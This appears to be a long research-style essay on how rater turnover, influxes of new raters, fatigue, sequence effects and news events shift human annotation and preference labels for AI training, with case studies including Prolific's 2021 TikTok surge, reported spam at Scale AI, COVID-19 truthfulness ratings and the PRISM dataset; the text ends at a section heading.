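A rater's labels can change abruptly between days, rather than gradually with experience or over a session. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which examples of a rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying. One annotator's rate was flat after the first fifth of the work. The other's rate for examples from 2026 papers jumped from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. A smooth curve fitted to all the labels would have made this jump look like gradual drift.

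Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) released a longer record in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, with six million annotations by 2,413 workers on a commercial labelling platform run by the Chinese company NetEase. Workers chose among three options in each task, for example picking the gesture that differed most from the others. A worker's accuracy on one set of tasks could differ from their overall accuracy by more than 50 points.

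Wang and colleagues calculated the autocorrelation of accuracy for two workers with over 50,000 annotations each, to measure whether good sets tend to follow good sets. It was above 0.3 at short gaps. At a correlation of 0.3, accuracy on one set accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy on the next, so good and bad spells seem to last, though weakly. Two very active workers are a small sample, and consecutive sets may simply have been similar in difficulty. Still, the result is some evidence against treating a worker's overall accuracy as permanent, as a manager might after seeing the Mechanical Turk averages.

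### The departure of weak workers

Suppose half of a group of new raters have a flip rate of 10% and the other half 30%, so the average is 20%. If four in five of the noisier half leave, the average falls to about 13%, which looks the same on a chart as learning, although no individual has changed.

Hata and colleagues tested what makes workers leave by hiring 1,134 people for a new verification job and randomly assigning them to different rules. Some had to get 96% of their last 30 attention checks right to be sure of acceptance, and others only 70%. Within each group, some could see their running score. The stricter rule did not make people more careful. Average scores ranged from 93.3% to 95.2% across the four versions, and the differences could be due to chance. The rules did affect how long people stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the 96% rule and could see their score, 200 stopped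 once it fell below 96%. Almost everyone who could see their score under the 70% rule continued.

Many of the 200 who left were probably ordinary workers who had made two errors. The 96% rule allowed one error in 30, and a worker with a true accuracy of 95% makes two or more errors in 30 checks about 45% of the time. This would also explain why the group's average score was only 1.6 points above that of the matching lenient group, even though three-quarters of its workers had left. The test of the averages covered only workers who had completed more than five tasks, so it left out roughly 460 people who had stopped by then.

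Because long-term workers were so consistent, Hata and colleagues tried predicting their late accuracy from their first tasks. In the question-writing job, a worker's average over the first five tasks predicted accuracy over the last tenth of their stay with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when the overall average was used for everyone. Each task required 14 questions with answers, so the prediction used 70 judged items per person. The test included only workers who went on to complete at least 200 tasks, so it shows that early scores can rank the people who stay, but not how well those scores would work for a typical new worker.

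Such early screening is harder with preference labels because there is no correct answer to score. A manager could instead repeat items and measure how often a rater gives the same label, but with 70 repeats the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. That is larger than the ten-point difference in repeat rates between a rater with a 20% flip rate (68%) and one with a 30% flip rate (58%).

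### Labels that depend on the previous item

Even a rater with steady skill and attention does not judge each item independently. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) found that a worker's label depended on that worker's previous label in three of four datasets, after accounting for the correct answer.

Workers choosing between two options tended to alternate their answers. The effect was largest when they judged which of two events came first. Among workers with at least 60% accuracy, having just given one answer cut the odds of giving it again by about 43%. An answer with a 50% chance of being chosen would therefore have about a 36% chance if the worker had just given it. This may be because people expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, or because they see each item in contrast to the last.

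Workers who scored translations on a 100-point scale showed the opposite effect, scoring a translation higher after a good one than after a bad one. Among the better workers, this effect shrank by about two-thirds between the first and last thirds of a 100-item batch, from 0.044 to 0.015 points for each point of the previous score. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people need time to settle on how to use the scale. Workers whose scores failed the quality checks showed a much stronger effect and no such improvement.

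Averaging over more workers removed surprisingly little of the bias from the preceding translation. The rating gap between translations that followed a good one and those that followed a bad one was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per translation and still 0.12 with 15. Every worker had seen the items in the same order, so they all made the same error. If each worker had seen the items in a separate random order, the errors would have been independent and would have averaged out.

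For preference labels, a tendency to alternate would mostly mean switching between the left and right answers. If the page places the answers at random, this would not favour any kind of answer. It would also add little noise. If the effect were as large as the one for event order, an answer with a true preference of 80% would be chosen about 75% to 84% of the time, depending on the previous choice, and 79.6% on average. The pull seen on the translation scale would matter more for absolute verdicts such as "both are bad".

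### New raters' preference labels

If raters learn with practice, a new rater's preference labels would be noisier than their later ones. A new cohort's labels would also be noisier if the less accurate raters tend to leave, because they have not left yet. If raters only get faster with experience, early labels need not be noisier in either case. Fatigue depends on how long someone has worked that day, so it can affect experienced raters as easily as new ones.

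How much the learning period matters depends on how many labels each person gives. Suppose raters have a flip rate of 30% for their first 40 labels and 20% afterwards. Someone who gives 2,000 labels then averages 20.2%, while someone who gives 50 averages 28%. The error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues proved implies that a dataset from raters who each give 50 labels would need about 1.9 times as many labels for the same precision as one with a 20% flip rate. The Mechanical Turk finding of stability is therefore compatible with a noisy week after sudden mass recruitment.

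The remedy depends on why labels improve with rater experience. If raters learn, a developer could discard or repeat everyone's first few dozen labels. If weak raters leave, the early labels of those who stay are fine, but the labels of those who left are suspect. Comparing long-term raters' early and late labels would separate the two explanations, provided the early and late pairs are equally difficult.

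Direct measurements on preference labels are scarce. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked time and quality over long sessions of preference labelling, with five annotators for each of three answer formats. The annotators first had two hours of training and 100 practice examples with feedback, so the results cover fatigue in trained raters but not the first labels of untrained ones. Five people per format are also too few to generalize much to other raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who review harmful content. The same workers may move to preference labelling while still under strain, but this is also untested.

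Repeat items are an awkward way to measure learning because both judgements would have to fall within a rater's first few dozen labels, so the repeat rate would partly measure memory. A better test would use pairs on which a clear majority of experienced raters already agree, including some fairly close ones, and scatter them at random through each newcomer's first few hundred labels. Plotting newcomers' agreement with that majority against the number of labels they have given, rather than the percentage of their stay, would show how long the learning period lasts.

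## Sudden influxes of new raters: Prolific in 2021 and Scale AI in 2023–24

New raters can change a dataset even if existing raters judge exactly as before. They may be different kinds of people with different sincere preferences, which changes the composition of the workforce, or they may be less careful or competent, which lowers the quality of the labels. Beginners lower the quality while they learn, but a sudden influx can also bring in people who never intend to do the work properly. An influx at the research panel Prolific in 2021 changed the composition, and one at the labelling company Scale AI in 2023–24 reportedly lowered the quality.

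### A viral video and a research panel

Prolific pays people to take part in research studies, and some preference labels come from its members. On 23 July 2021 Sarah Frank, who had just left high school in Florida, recommended the site on TikTok as a way to earn extra money. The video had 4.1 million views within a month. It brought in around 30,000 sign-ups, mostly from women in their twenties, according to Prolific's own account, *We recently went viral on TikTok* (Charalambides, 2021).

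Before the video, women gave about half of the responses on Prolific. Their share rose as high as 75% for a few days and then fell to about 60%, according to Prolific's co-founder Phelim Bradley, whom Futurism quoted from The Verge. If the existing participants stayed evenly split, newcomers must have supplied at least half of all responses at the peak.

Bradley said the surge disrupted about 4,600 studies, around a third of those active at the time, and expected the vast majority to be salvageable, according to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021). The Verge's article, which MyJoyOnline republished in part, opens with the more pessimistic claim that thousands of studies had to throw out weeks of data. The 4,600 figure is best read as the number of studies with a skewed sample, since many may have lost little or no data.

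Researchers noticed the influx because their samples had unusually high shares of women. On 6 August Sebastian Deri posted that 91% of the respondents in a 300-person study were women and 7% were men, although the study had no unusual restrictions on who could take part. A member of Stanford's behavioural lab wrote on Prolific's forum that women now made up perhaps 85% of participants in many studies, with an average age of around 21. The same person wrote that the US pool had grown by 40,000 people, which is more than the number of sign-ups Prolific attributed to the video, so at least one of the figures is imprecise.

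Finding the cause took longer. The psychologist Hannah Schacter suggested the TikTok video as the explanation on 12 August, 20 days after Frank posted it. By then, a vendor delivering preference labels every week would have sent two full batches and nearly finished a third. The survey researchers could also notice the change in participants because they routinely ask for age and gender. A vendor that records only the prompt, the answers and the choice would have had no such warning.

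Until then, Prolific had left researchers to control the demographics of their samples. Afterwards it credited them with up to the full platform fee for most studies since 24 July in which fewer than 25% of participants were men. It added a filter for the date participants joined and temporarily made its representative samples free. Researchers could also require at least 20 previous submissions, which roughly recreated the mid-July pool. Prolific later set up a team to balance demographics and spot such surges sooner.

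For preference labels, the join date is the most useful of these because it identifies new raters even when their age and gender are unknown.

Charalambides apologises for the quality of the data but describes no problem other than who answered. Neither that account nor the press coverage gives attention-check scores, repeat rates or accuracy for the newcomers, who may have been as careful as anyone else. If they were, no individual preference label from that summer would be wrong, and the flip rate would not have changed. The dataset would still be biased towards the tastes of young women, but only on pairs where those tastes differ from other people's.

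### Weighting by rater group

Survey researchers correct a skewed sample by giving each group a weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the raters

If the target were an even split between men and women, each woman's response at Prolific's peak would get a weight of 0.50 / 0.75, or 0.67, and each man's would get a weight of 0.50 / 0.25, or 2. A developer training a reward model could multiply each label's loss by its rater's weight.

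Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this kind of correction on models that detect offensive language. They started from 3,000 tweets with 15 human judgements each and simulated a population in which half the people were quicker to call a tweet offensive than the other half. Then they deleted half of the stricter group's labels, so two-thirds of the remaining labels came from the more lenient group. The formula gives weights of 0.75 for the lenient group's labels and 1.5 for the stricter group's. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the correction amounts to putting each of the stricter group's labels into the training data twice.

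Models trained on the skewed pools gave worse probabilities. The average gap between a model's prediction and the share of annotators who called the tweet offensive widened as the two groups grew further apart. With the correction, the gap stayed close to that of models trained on a balanced pool. However, the models' F1 scores, which measure how well they classify tweets as offensive or inoffensive, hardly differed between pools. Similarly, an influx of raters could shift a reward model's reward gaps while its accuracy on a test set stays the same.

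The correction did not help with hate speech, which is rare in these tweets, though there were some signs of improvement on tweets that annotators had disagreed about. The simulation also favors weighting, because everyone in a group has the same probability of calling a given tweet offensive. In a real influx, the new members of a group may differ from the old ones. Weighting Prolific's responses by gender alone would restore the balance between men and women, but the women's responses would still come largely from people aged about 21. Weighting by age and gender in combination would fix that if enough older women had taken part.

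Weighting reduces precision because it relies heavily on the smaller group. In Deri's study of 300 people, 91% (273) were women and 7% (21) were men. If answers vary equally within the two groups, an average that gives each group equal weight is about as precise as one from a balanced sample of 78 people.

### Careless newcomers

Weighting assumes that people in every group report what they really think. Suppose 100 regular raters, half of them women, compare two answers. Answer A appeals to 70% of women and 50% of men, so 60% of the raters choose it. Then 100 newcomers join. The table gives the expected share choosing A, before and after weighting men and women equally.

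| Newcomers | Share choosing A | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 100 women who judge carefully | 65% | 60% |
| 50 women and 50 men who guess | 55% | 55% |
| 100 women who guess | 55% | 53% |

Weighting fully corrects the result when the newcomers are careful. It has no effect when equal numbers of men and women guess, because the mix of raters is already right. When 100 women guess, weighting moves the result further from 60%, because the extra women raise the share while their guessing lowers it, and weighting removes only the increase.

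An analyst who could identify the guessers could drop them, which would restore the 60% but leave only the original 100 raters. The guessers' labels contain no information about the answers, so no weight can make them useful.

Researchers measured how an influx to Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2020 affected both the composition and the quality of the participant pool. In *Turking in the time of COVID*, Arechar and Rand (2021) analysed 15,539 responses to 23 of their group's studies between February and July 2020. The share of new accounts per study rose from 17% to 34% after the US government announced social distancing rules on 16 March and millions of people lost their jobs. The new workers were less likely than the regulars to be white or to be Democrats, which brought the sample closer to the US population.

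Arechar and Rand compared three cohorts during the lockdown: regulars, people who joined in the three weeks before it, and people who joined after it began. The regulars had needed at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate when first recruited. The researchers dropped those requirements on 24 February, so they applied to neither of the newer cohorts.

| Check | Regulars | Joined just before lockdown | Joined after lockdown began |
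|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same personal details in a follow-up | 97% | 91% | 88% |
| Completed "dog is to puppy as cat is to ___" | 100% | 92% | 87% |
| Gave at least one odd answer in a reasoning test | 15% | 29% | 38% |

An odd answer here is neither the correct one nor the tempting wrong one, which suggests that the person misread the question or guessed. Only this check clearly separated the two groups of newcomers. On the other two checks, the difference between the groups could be due to chance, and Arechar and Rand report a clear shortfall against the regulars only for people who joined after the lockdown began. On the reasoning test, however, people who joined just before the lockdown were already 14 points worse than the regulars, and the latest arrivals were 23 points worse. Much of the fall in quality on that test therefore seems to come from opening the study to everyone, and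 the rest from the lockdown. The two causes are easy to confuse in practice, because a company that needs many raters quickly may relax its entry requirements at the same time.

Very few of the new workers answered everything at random. They also took longer over the studies than the regulars, so a rule that flags only fast workers would have missed them. Arechar and Rand found that workers improved slightly with experience, but the regulars did better than newcomers who had completed a similar number of the group's studies. These checks all measure attention or consistency in surveys, and the effect on a choice between two chatbot answers is unknown.

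Careless answers can also distort the demographic data used for weighting. Many of the new accounts belonged to people who said they were both non-white and Republican, an unusual combination in the United States, and Arechar and Rand wondered whether some had clicked at random. When they kept only people who had given the same details twice, the differences in gender and ethnicity were no longer significant, though the sample was small. If 5% of raters belong to a minority and one rater in ten ticks yes or no at random, about 9.5% will appear to belong to it, and more than half of those will be random clickers. A developer who gives this group extra weight would give more influence to the least careful raters.

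If raters aren't separated into cohorts, the cause of a fall in quality can be unclear. On Lucid, another survey platform, academic demand for respondents rose by 200% in 2020, and suppliers struggled at first to find enough new people. Respondents' attention declined between March and July. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) note that suppliers may have filled the gap with lower-quality respondents, and that the pandemic may also have distracted people who had previously paid attention.

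### Spam at Scale AI

Scale AI hires large numbers of contractors to write and judge training data for AI developers. In June 2025 Inc. magazine reported on internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme to train Google's AI systems that was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields. According to Landymore's summary of the report, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the documents call spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Memos and guidelines called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

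A former contractor who had managed a queue of work told Inc. that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients required, and that Scale's allocation team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the queue manager's team. According to former contractors, there were too few people to catch all the spammers, many were paid anyway, and some of those removed came back by using a VPN to disguise their location.

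Scale rejected the story as full of inaccuracies. A spokesperson said that the documents show "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This claim is about how much spam reached Google, and it is compatible with Scale having received spam. Landymore gives no figure for the amount that reached Google or for the share of submissions that were spam.

Even a good filter lets more spam through when spam makes up more of the submissions. For example, a filter might catch 90% of spam and wrongly reject 5% of honest work. If 10% of submissions are spam, about 1% of what the customer receives will be spam. If half of submissions are spam, nearly 10% will be. If the reviewers are also so overwhelmed that they catch only half of the spam, about a third of the delivery will be spam.

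Landymore speculates that Google's models learned from some of the gibberish and that this might help explain the errors in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Testing this would require knowing which submissions were used in training, then comparing models trained with and without them. In 2023, Google said that ratings from raters at other contractors do not directly affect its models' output and are only one of several ways it promotes accuracy. It is unclear how much this limits the damage, since a reward model also influences a chatbot indirectly.

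The examples of spam are pieces of writing, and Landymore does not say whether the programme's preference labels were affected. A bogus preference would be harder to catch, because a careless click on answer A looks the same as a considered one. With writing, a reviewer can recognise gibberish, and supervisors could run suspicious text through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect machine-written text. A random click would be wrong half the time on any pair where the rater would have had a preference.

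The country bans responded to poor-quality work by restricting where raters came from. They would exclude honest contributors from Kenya but miss spammers in other countries and any who used a VPN to appear to be in one. If the honest contributors had distinctive preferences, excluding them would also bias the data.

Other suppliers to Google were under strain in the same period. In Alba's *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (2023), six contract workers describe a growing workload and more complex tasks as Google raced to catch up with OpenAI. Workers said they had little training and assessed answers on subjects outside their expertise, with deadlines as short as three minutes. One had recently given a preference label on a subject then in the news, comparing two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care. Google replied that some workers who worried about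 accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. The article describes working conditions and includes no measurement of how often the labels were wrong.

### Early and late recruits to the same study

Raters recruited at different times can differ even without a viral video or hiring drive. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, paid people on Prolific to mark where a news interviewer paraphrased a guest. Everyone first took a training session, planned to last 15 minutes, with two comprehension checks and two attention checks. For one set of 100 exchanges, the researchers ran training rounds on six days in June 2023. People in later rounds took longer over the training and were less likely to pass the checks.

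Wegmann and colleagues could not establish why. Individual learning cannot be the reason, because each person was doing the training for the first time. The most eager participants may join a new study first, leaving a less attentive pool for later rounds, or the days themselves may have differed. For later parts of the project, they recruited everyone at once, which avoids the problem.

They expect little effect on the released labels, because they excluded anyone who failed a check. That is reasonable, though some careless people pass by luck, and a weaker intake contains more of them. The result should concern any project that has its answer pairs rated in order, because the recruits may change at the same time as the models they judge. Mixing old and new pairs in every round would prevent this.

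### Turnover in 2025 and 2026

Rapid hiring and firing continue at the companies that supply raters. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI. The feature follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project of several hundred people. The project paused two days after she started and was cancelled a few days later. Her next project held an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed the contract, at half past six on a Sunday evening. She then assessed chatbot conversations against set criteria until she had to sleep.

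She was therefore new to the task and increasingly tired when she gave her first labels on that project. These were probably absolute ratings rather than comparisons, since she scored conversations for qualities such as tone and following instructions. One person's account cannot establish how common this is, and the feature includes no data on her accuracy or anyone else's.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the Communications Workers of America union, covers inadequate training, time pressure and loss of access to work among US data workers. These conditions could plausibly lead to poor labels, but they aren't direct evidence of label quality.

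Some contractors hired to help train OpenAI's models reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors, but that figure doesn't show what share of them broke the rules or how many labels were machine-generated.

Random clicking lowers agreement, but raters who asked the same chatbot which of two answers was better would tend to agree with one another and to repeat their choices later. Their labels would look unusually reliable while carrying any bias the chatbot had, such as one toward long answers. A manager watching only for a fall in agreement could mistake an influx of such raters for an improvement in data quality.

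## News events during collection: COVID-19 judgements and the PRISM dataset

The influxes at Prolific and Scale AI changed who gave the labels. A major news event might also change how existing raters judge, because they learn something from it or it changes what seems important to them. The two kinds of change are hard to tell apart when they happen in the same weeks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one research group collected the same judgements four times as the news developed.

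### The same statements, four months running

*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2021) used 60 statements about COVID-19 from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, all from February to early April 2020. PolitiFact's experts had rated each statement on a six-level scale from "pants-on-fire" to "true", and the researchers picked ten from each level. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated the statements on the same scale. They looked for evidence with a search engine that excluded PolitiFact's pages, then gave the URL of a source and wrote an explanation of at least 15 words.

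Each worker earned $1.50 for rating six of the statements and two gold items, one clearly true and one clearly false. A hundred workers completed the task in May 2020, which gave ten ratings per statement. The researchers repeated the exercise in June, July and August, each time with 100 new workers. They also invited earlier workers back, and 29 returned in June, 42 in July and 71 in August.

New workers were worse at recognising false claims in later months, although Roitero and colleagues had expected people to improve as the facts became more widely known. In May and June, the workers' average ratings clearly followed the experts' scale, but the match was weaker in July and weakest in August. Other measures also worsened, though not all at the same time.

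| Measure | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New workers who failed the quality checks, out of all who started | 46 of 334 | 40 of 269 | 116 of 436 | 54 of 278 |
| Seconds per statement, new workers | 222 | 168 | 182 | 140 |
| Seconds per statement, returning workers | – | 190 | 199 | 213 |
| Correlation of new workers' single ratings with those from May | – | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
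| Noise among the answers examined by hand | 15% | 20% | 51% | 75% |

For the last row, the researchers read answers about the 24 statements that workers most consistently misjudged. They counted an answer as noise if its source was unrelated to the statement, such as a Wikipedia page defining "truthfulness", and its explanation gave no reason for the rating. The percentages probably overstate the noise in each batch as a whole, because these statements had the most errors.

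### Knowledge, effort or a different pool

The decline seems to reflect scattered answers more than a new shared opinion shaped by the news. If the news had moved most workers' opinions in the same direction by midsummer, the July and August ratings should resemble each other, but their correlation was only 0.08, the lowest of any two months. May and June had the highest. The age of the statements doesn't explain the decline either. In every batch, workers made more errors on statements from April than on those from February and early March, regardless of how long ago the statements had appeared.

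Reduced effort fits the evidence better. New workers in August spent 37% less time per statement than new workers in May, and practice cannot explain the difference because both groups were doing the task for the first time. The reduced effort was hard to detect from the number of searches, which averaged more than one per statement in every batch, but workers used the results differently. In May, about 40% of the sources they chose were the first search result. In July and August the choices looked more like random clicks, and in August there was a spike at the eighth to tenth results. Roitero and colleagues suspect that some workers were scrolling to the bottom to finish quickly.

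The design cannot show whether similar workers took less care in August or less careful workers had arrived. The researchers barred everyone who had already taken part, so the keenest workers may have joined the earlier batches and been unavailable for later ones. The same may have happened when Wegmann and colleagues recruited people on Prolific in several rounds. The batches were similar in age, education and political views, so demographic weighting would have made little difference here, though it could have helped after Prolific's influx.

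The quality checks give some evidence that the pool of workers changed. The failure rate was higher in July, at 116 of 436 against 46 of 334. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large, although Roitero and colleagues dismiss it as insignificant. Failures then fell in August, when the answers were noisiest. The main check required only that a worker rate the clearly true item above the clearly false one. Someone rating both at random would pass 42% of the time, and a single failure did not end the task.

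Returning workers help separate the effect of the news from the effect of changes in the worker pool. Their average error stayed roughly stable, even though they had lived through the same summer as the new workers. They also did at least as well as new workers in nearly every comparison, and the difference was clearest between people who had started in May or June and new workers from July or August. The pandemic news therefore probably did not make everyone a worse judge, although the returning workers' practice could have hidden some harm.

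Roitero and colleagues attribute the returning workers' results to experience. Selection could explain them just as well, because people who agree to repeat a demanding task may have been more careful from the start. Comparing their first-month ratings with those of workers who never returned would help settle this, and the data are public. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a thesis that includes this study, summarises its longitudinal findings as "improvement over time", but in the COVID-19 study that description fits only the returning workers.

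The evidence available for checking the same statements had also changed. When two workers typed the same query in the same month, 64% of the websites in their top ten results matched, compared with 42% when they searched in different months. Workers struggled to verify a claim that truck drivers couldn't get meals at fast-food restaurants, because newer stories about a driver shortage had displaced the earlier coverage. Some workers checking a statement about Mardi Gras in 2020 found information about 2021. Raters who look up facts before choosing between two chatbot answers could have the same difficulty.

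Some careful answers may reflect a pandemic-related bias. On five statements, mostly about how the virus spreads or how long it survives, most workers chose a middle rating even though they had found articles calling the claim false. Some explained that it was safer to assume the worst. A preference rater who reasoned this way would favour the more cautious of two answers. Without ratings of similar health claims from a calmer period, nobody can tell whether the pandemic caused this or whether people always treat health warnings leniently.

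These were absolute verdicts that could be compared with an expert answer, so the error rates do not carry over to preference labels. The effect of careless work on preference labels can still be calculated, because a random click has a flip rate of 50%. If three-quarters of a batch of preference labels were random and the rest had a flip rate of 20%, the overall flip rate would be 42.5%. Under the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues proved, the developer would then need 16 times as many labels for the same precision as with a flip rate of 20% throughout.

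### PRISM and the war in Gaza

PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistent scores, is much closer to ordinary preference data. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". These are absolute ratings, but ranking the answers to one prompt by score turns them into preference labels.

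Collection ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023, starting 46 days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. A clustering program sorted the opening prompts by topic and placed 320 of them (4.0%) in a group about the Israel–Palestine conflict, compared with 401 in a group about elections and political parties and 158 in one about abortion. It left about 30% of prompts unsorted, so the conflict's true share could be somewhat higher.

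Kirk and colleagues say the collection dates affected what people discussed, giving the conflict and Christmas as examples. The instructions also affected the topics, since each participant was supposed to hold two conversations about something controversial, two about something that reflected their values, and two about anything they liked. The conflict came up significantly more often in the controversial conversations, so the 4.0% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary chatbot users asked about it that month.

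When participants write their own prompts, a shift in topics alone can change which model wins more often. Suppose one model wins 60% of comparisons on controversial prompts and 45% on all others. If a fifth of prompts are controversial, it wins 48% overall. If a war raises that share to two-fifths, it wins 51%, even though no rater has changed their mind about any answer. In PRISM, Zephyr-7b did rank high in the controversial conversations but not in the open ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

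The effect on a reward model is less direct, because it scores each answer given the prompt. Extra questions about a war would give the model more training on answers about the war and leave less of the labelling budget for other subjects, but they would not by themselves teach it anything false about recipes. They might also add more pairs in which one model refuses to answer, and PRISM participants scored refusals lower.

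The participants who asked about the event may also differ from the rest. PRISM participants from the Middle East were more likely than others to raise the conflict, and 94% of those Middle Eastern participants were from Israel. If labels on the conflict differ from the rest of the dataset, the reason could be the subject, the war or the people who chose to discuss it.

PRISM has no ratings of the same answers by the same people from a month before the war, such as September 2023, so it cannot show whether the war changed anyone's preferences. Researchers followed up PRISM participants two years later, but too much else had changed by then to isolate the effect of the war.

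Comparing early and late labels within the collection month would not recover the missing baseline, and would also be difficult. Kirk and colleagues found a group of 23 opening prompts that asked for the model's view of the conflict in nearly the same words, but different participants saw answers from different models. Even when both prompts and answers were almost identical, scores within a group spanned 36 points on average. An analyst would need many such cases to detect a modest shift caused by the news.

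During the month of collection, attackers flooded the PRISM website with traffic on 28 November and 1 December, interrupting participants' sessions. Most of those affected came back hours or days later to finish, and Kirk and colleagues warn that these participants' data may differ from the rest. An analyst could compare scores from before and after each attack, which is impossible for the outbreak of the war. But fighting in Gaza also resumed on 1 December after a week-long truce, so a change in scores on that date would have at least two possible causes.

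### Comparing people questioned before and after an event

Political scientists face the same problem when a dramatic event occurs partway through an opinion survey. They often treat it as a natural experiment, with people interviewed before the event as the control group and people interviewed afterwards as the treatment group. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. In *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2019) explain when this comparison can be trusted, which depends mainly on two assumptions.

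*Excludability* means that the date of the interview affects a person's answer only through the event. A second event on the same day would break this assumption, and so would an existing trend. Reactions to the event are a subtler problem. After a terrorist attack, for example, the government makes speeches and the opposition decides whether to support it, so the survey measures the combined effect of the attack and the response. The timing may also be deliberate, as when a newspaper holds back a story about a scandal until it will do the most damage.

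*Temporal ignorability* means that the timing of the interview is as good as random. Formally, each person has two potential answers, Y(0) without the event and Y(1) with it, and T, which records whether the interview came after the event, must be independent of both. Surveys often violate this because interviewers reach retired people sooner than busy ones, or finish one region before starting the next. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a thesis from UCLA, notes that even a completely unexpected event can divide the sample by region if the fieldwork moves from place to place. The event may also affect who agrees to take part.

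Muñoz and colleagues demonstrate the method with the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015, which happened while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in France. Satisfaction with the government, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.88 points higher among people interviewed after the attack. But they were also younger, more educated, harder to reach and less likely to support the governing party. The researchers therefore kept only interviews within 20 days of the attack, which reduced the sample from 1,867 people to about 300. They also weighted the earlier group to resemble the later one and adjusted for region. The estimate rose to 1.07 points. This is a change in the level of a rating, and it may not carry over to preference labels.

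Researchers can test the assumptions by comparing the two groups' backgrounds, trying narrower windows around the event, and checking whether more people refused to answer afterwards. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the analysis for a date when nothing happened, or for a question or country that the event should not have affected. Of the 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, 33 compared the groups' backgrounds, but only 11 looked for an earlier trend and six tried placebo dates before the event.

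Such checks matter because false positives are common. Frese (2026), in *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, ran more than 40 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. A test at the usual 5% level should find a nonexistent effect one time in 20, but the standard methods found one more than twice as often. The main reasons were changes in who was answering during fieldwork and trends in the answers themselves, both of which also occur in labelling projects that last for months.

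### The method applied to a labelling project

Suppose a company has raters compare chatbot answers on many subjects, and one Wednesday the news breaks that a chatbot's bad medical advice has killed someone. The company wants to know whether raters now favour more cautious medical answers, so it looks at pairs of answers written before the news in which one is clearly more cautious.

| Pairs | Chose the cautious answer, two weeks before | Two weeks after | Change |
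|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 55% | 65% | +10 points |
| Other subjects | 55% | 57% | +2 points |

The 2-point rise on other subjects is an estimate of the effect of anything that changed labels generally, such as a new page layout. Subtracting it leaves an estimated effect of 8 points on medical pairs, assuming those general causes would have affected both kinds of pair equally.

The company has an advantage over a pollster because it decides who judges what. It can shuffle the pairs so the mix is the same before and after the news, and limit the comparison to raters who worked in both periods. New recruits then cannot cause the difference, as they may have in the COVID-19 batches. Raters who found the story upsetting might still quit or skip medical pairs, so the company should also check whether quitting or skipping became more common.

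Checking excludability requires the project's own records. If a manager responded to the story by telling raters to be stricter about medical advice, the 8 points combine the effects of the news and the instruction. The company would probably want to keep the effect of the instruction. A new AI model's release is a poor event for this method because the developer chooses the date and other changes often come with the release.

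As a placebo test, the company could repeat the calculation for 20 dates in quiet weeks. By chance alone, the real date would show the largest rise of the 21 only about 5% of the time. The company could also check that labels changed less among raters in countries where the story received little coverage.

Detecting an 8-point effect reliably would take roughly 1,200 labels in each of the table's four groups, and more if a few raters supplied most of them. A project that collects only a few hundred medical labels a fortnight would usually miss it. A large project could detect the shift but would still have to decide whether it was an error, because raters may have learned of real risks in chatbots' medical advice from the story. Repeating the comparison in later fortnights would show whether the shift fades, as it would in an episode, or persists.

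## A jump in ratings: Netflix in 2004

The company in the medical example knows when the news broke and looks for a change in the labels. In other cases, an analyst can see an obvious change in the data but has no record of what caused it. This happened with Netflix, which asked customers to rate films from one to five stars and later released more than 100 million dated ratings for a public contest to improve its recommendations.

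In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) analysed the ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In early 2004 the mean rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Each point on Koren's chart averages 100,000 ratings, so the jump is too large to be due to chance.

### Three explanations

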